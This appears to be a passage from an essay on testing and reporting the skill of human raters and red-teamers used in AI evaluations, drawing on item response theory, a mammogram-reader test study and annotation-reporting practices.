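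Item response theory can be worth the trouble when people choose their own items. In the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a model that used it accounted for 57% of the differences in later accuracy, compared with 34% for simple averages. In the second season, after 200 questions, the figures were 53% and 41%. If all raters judge the same items, a plain percentage will usually rank the raters in much the same order. Estimating difficulty also takes many people per item, so a project with three raters can use the method only if a larger group has tried the items first.

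A related model separates skill from strictness. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) apply it to ratings of hateful comments, where the odds of choosing one option over the next weaker one are

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

In this formula, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how demanding the question is, α is how reluctant the rater is to call things hateful, and τ is the extra threshold for option k. Reluctance doesn't make someone a bad rater, and the model can adjust for it before comparing comments.

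The model can also show that a scale isn't working, even when raters agree. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate nearly 6,000 comments. The language models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence (an alpha of 0.76), but the thresholds for the five options were out of order, so a higher option didn't reliably mean a more violent comment. The same problem had occurred when people answered a question about genocide, and the designers cut its five options to two.

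### What a test of mammogram readers found

Professional raters in other fields have taken work-sample tests for decades. In Britain, more than 800 people who read mammograms (breast X-rays) for the national screening programme take a test called PERFORMS. Each set has 60 difficult cases, in which cancer is far more common than in normal screening, and readers get feedback on every case.

*The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* compares the test-set scores of 452 readers in England with their performance over three years of work. Test scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the rate of cancers found, 0.15 with the rate of women called back for more tests, and 0.26 with the share of those women who had cancer. All three correlations are lower than the average of 0.33 for work samples in hiring research.

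The figures probably understate how well the test measures skill. Readers had to study at least 4,500 cases over the three years as the first of two readers, which at the average rate would include about 35 cancers. Luck alone would make the number found vary by about six either way, so the real-life record is a noisy measure of skill. All the readers were also trained and practised, which narrows the range of skill among them.

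The test was more useful for finding weak readers. Those who had scored far below the rest on any set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in actual screening, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. A 9% difference matters in a screening programme. Organisers of AI evaluations should perhaps expect something similar, and use tests to find people who need training or a different task before relying on test scores to rank the rest.

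### A test for red-teamers

Raw success rates mostly reflect the target and the time allowed, so a fair test would give everyone the same targets, time and instructions. The targets could be frozen copies of models with flaws that the organisers know about. The organisers could estimate how hard each flaw is to find from how many earlier testers found it. The flaws should range from easy to very hard, so that the strongest testers don't all get full marks, as 72 players did in the 2025 contest.

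The time limit has to be generous, because a single attempt took nearly seven exchanges on average in Kim and colleagues' 45-minute sessions. Even an afternoon would be short, and organisers may want one score for a few hours' work and another for a week's. They should also publish the instructions, because Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without them.

The number, severity and novelty of the flaws a red team finds need separate scores, because a single total can hide one dangerous new flaw among a dozen mild ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores automated attackers this way and also records false positives and whether each flaw can be triggered again.

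False positives matter because people can find more real flaws by reporting everything that looks suspicious. When researchers paid 30 web developers to search a small application with seven known security holes, nobody found all seven, and those who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate.

The people who judge the severity of red-team findings need testing too. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found no agreed criteria for choosing people to check these findings, and their interviewees had used online workers, students and collaborators. At a minimum, judges should not know who made each finding.

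### A report paragraph before and after

A typical description might read as follows (both examples are invented):

> Six expert annotators with biology degrees and experience of AI annotation judged 600 answers. Agreement was high (alpha = 0.81).

A better version is longer, but still fits in one paragraph:

> Six raters judged 600 answers. All have biology degrees, which we confirmed with their universities, and report one to four years of AI annotation. Nine applicants took a 60-item entrance test in May 2026, and we accepted the six who got at least 45 right. We then hid 60 new test items among the answers, half of them with a planted error. Two biologists outside the project wrote the answer key. Raters caught 63% to 90% of the planted errors (standard errors of 5 to 9 points) and rejected 3% to 17% of the sound items. When we repeated 40 answers a week later, raters gave the same verdict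 88% of the time. Agreement between raters was 0.81. We did not test their knowledge of virology, which 50 of the answers covered.

The longer version shows that even the best rater missed about one in ten planted errors, and that readers should be careful with the virology results. The scores come from new items, so luck in the entrance test didn't inflate them. The paragraph also states how the organisers chose the hidden items, how often they appeared and what the pass threshold was, which is most of what *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) asks for about such items.

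Existing checklists, including the one by Wei and colleagues, are a good base for describing evaluators. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report graders' qualifications, number, recruitment and training, and how well the graders agreed with each other. Their sample text describes five graders with microbiology doctorates and two hours of training. One more sentence could have reported how well those graders did when tested on answers with known errors.

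Developers have published screening results before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose its labellers, including the approximate pass marks. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI gave no further information of this kind for GPT-4 and follow-up work.

### Objections to testing evaluators

The most obvious obstacle is the time that testing takes. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that known-answer tasks need a lot of lead time, because organisers have to explore the data to make enough of them with enough variety. At three minutes per item, a 100-item test takes each rater five hours, which is feasible for a large project. But the Amazon annotators needed 68 minutes per case, so even 20 cases would take each of them almost 23 hours. In such projects, organisers could test people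 on parts of a case, such as a single page of code with a planted fault. If even that takes too long, they can write "not tested".

Test items also leak. Research on visible gold describes how workers learn to recognise and flag test items when organisers reuse a small pool. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test set for AI models the same from one round to the next, replace the rest, and publish none of it. The same approach would work for people, but outsiders can't check a test they never see, so publishing retired items would help. Chatbots are a harder problem because raters can use them to answer items that never leaked. One possible defence is to include errors that current chatbots miss, since a rater who misses exactly those may be copying from a chatbot.

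Scores are personal information, and in a panel of three virologists, colleagues could easily guess who came last. Reports can give group ranges and keep individual scores private, while each rater sees their own. Many professionals seem willing to accept this. Of the 706 mammogram readers invited to the English study, 582 agreed to let the researchers see their real-life records.

Some tests would contain hazardous information, because raters who check answers about pathogens need to be tested on pathogens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of public reports, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. The institute could also hold the test questions and confirm the raters' scores. Organisers could instead use harmless material that requires the same skill, such as instructions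 for growing a safe bacterium, but they would have to check that people who do well on the harmless test also do well on the hazardous one.

A more serious worry is that tests will screen out minority viewpoints. Jafari and colleagues think their three psychiatrists still disagreed after training because they had different professional frameworks. A pass mark based on the majority's ratings could have removed one of them for holding a different view. Statistical methods can do the same without anyone intending it. *am-ELO* (2025) estimates annotators' ability while ranking AI models, and treats annotators with negative ability as anomalous. Such annotators tend to prefer the models that the rest rank lower, which may reflect carelessness or a consistent and defensible taste.

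Tests can also reward agreement with the people who wrote them. In 2022, OpenAI's labellers had to agree with its researchers roughly 75% of the time on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. This requirement makes sense if the job is to apply the researchers' policy. But agreement doesn't show that either side is right, so a report should call the result "agreement with our researchers" rather than accuracy.

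Counting only checkable errors towards passing reduces both problems. For example, a wrong dose is an error regardless of a psychiatrist's views on disclaimers. Outside experts can write the answer key, and raters should be able to challenge it. Item response theory also helps, because an item that the best raters get wrong more often than the weakest probably has a faulty key. Some bias will remain, since the test writers still choose which errors to plant, and a test full of factual mistakes will favour people who care about facts over people who notice cruelty. The profile should therefore name the kinds of error in the test.

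### When to ask people about themselves

For some questions, people's own answers are the best evidence. Nobody else can say whether a person has lived with depression or faced prejudice in job interviews, and asking for proof would often be intrusive. Kim and colleagues therefore had good reason to ask applicants about their experiences of being stereotyped. The profile should list such experiences as lived experience and list skill at judging separately.

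Similarly, only the rater knows whether they would rather not read about suicide, or which subjects would hold their attention for 400 answers. Raters have little reason to exaggerate these preferences if their answers affect which tasks they get and not whether they get paid.

Self-reports also help match people to tasks. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many areas, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they were comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. No organiser could test everyone on every dialect and community, so it is practical to ask first and then give a short test on Nigerian slang, for example, only to people who say they know it.
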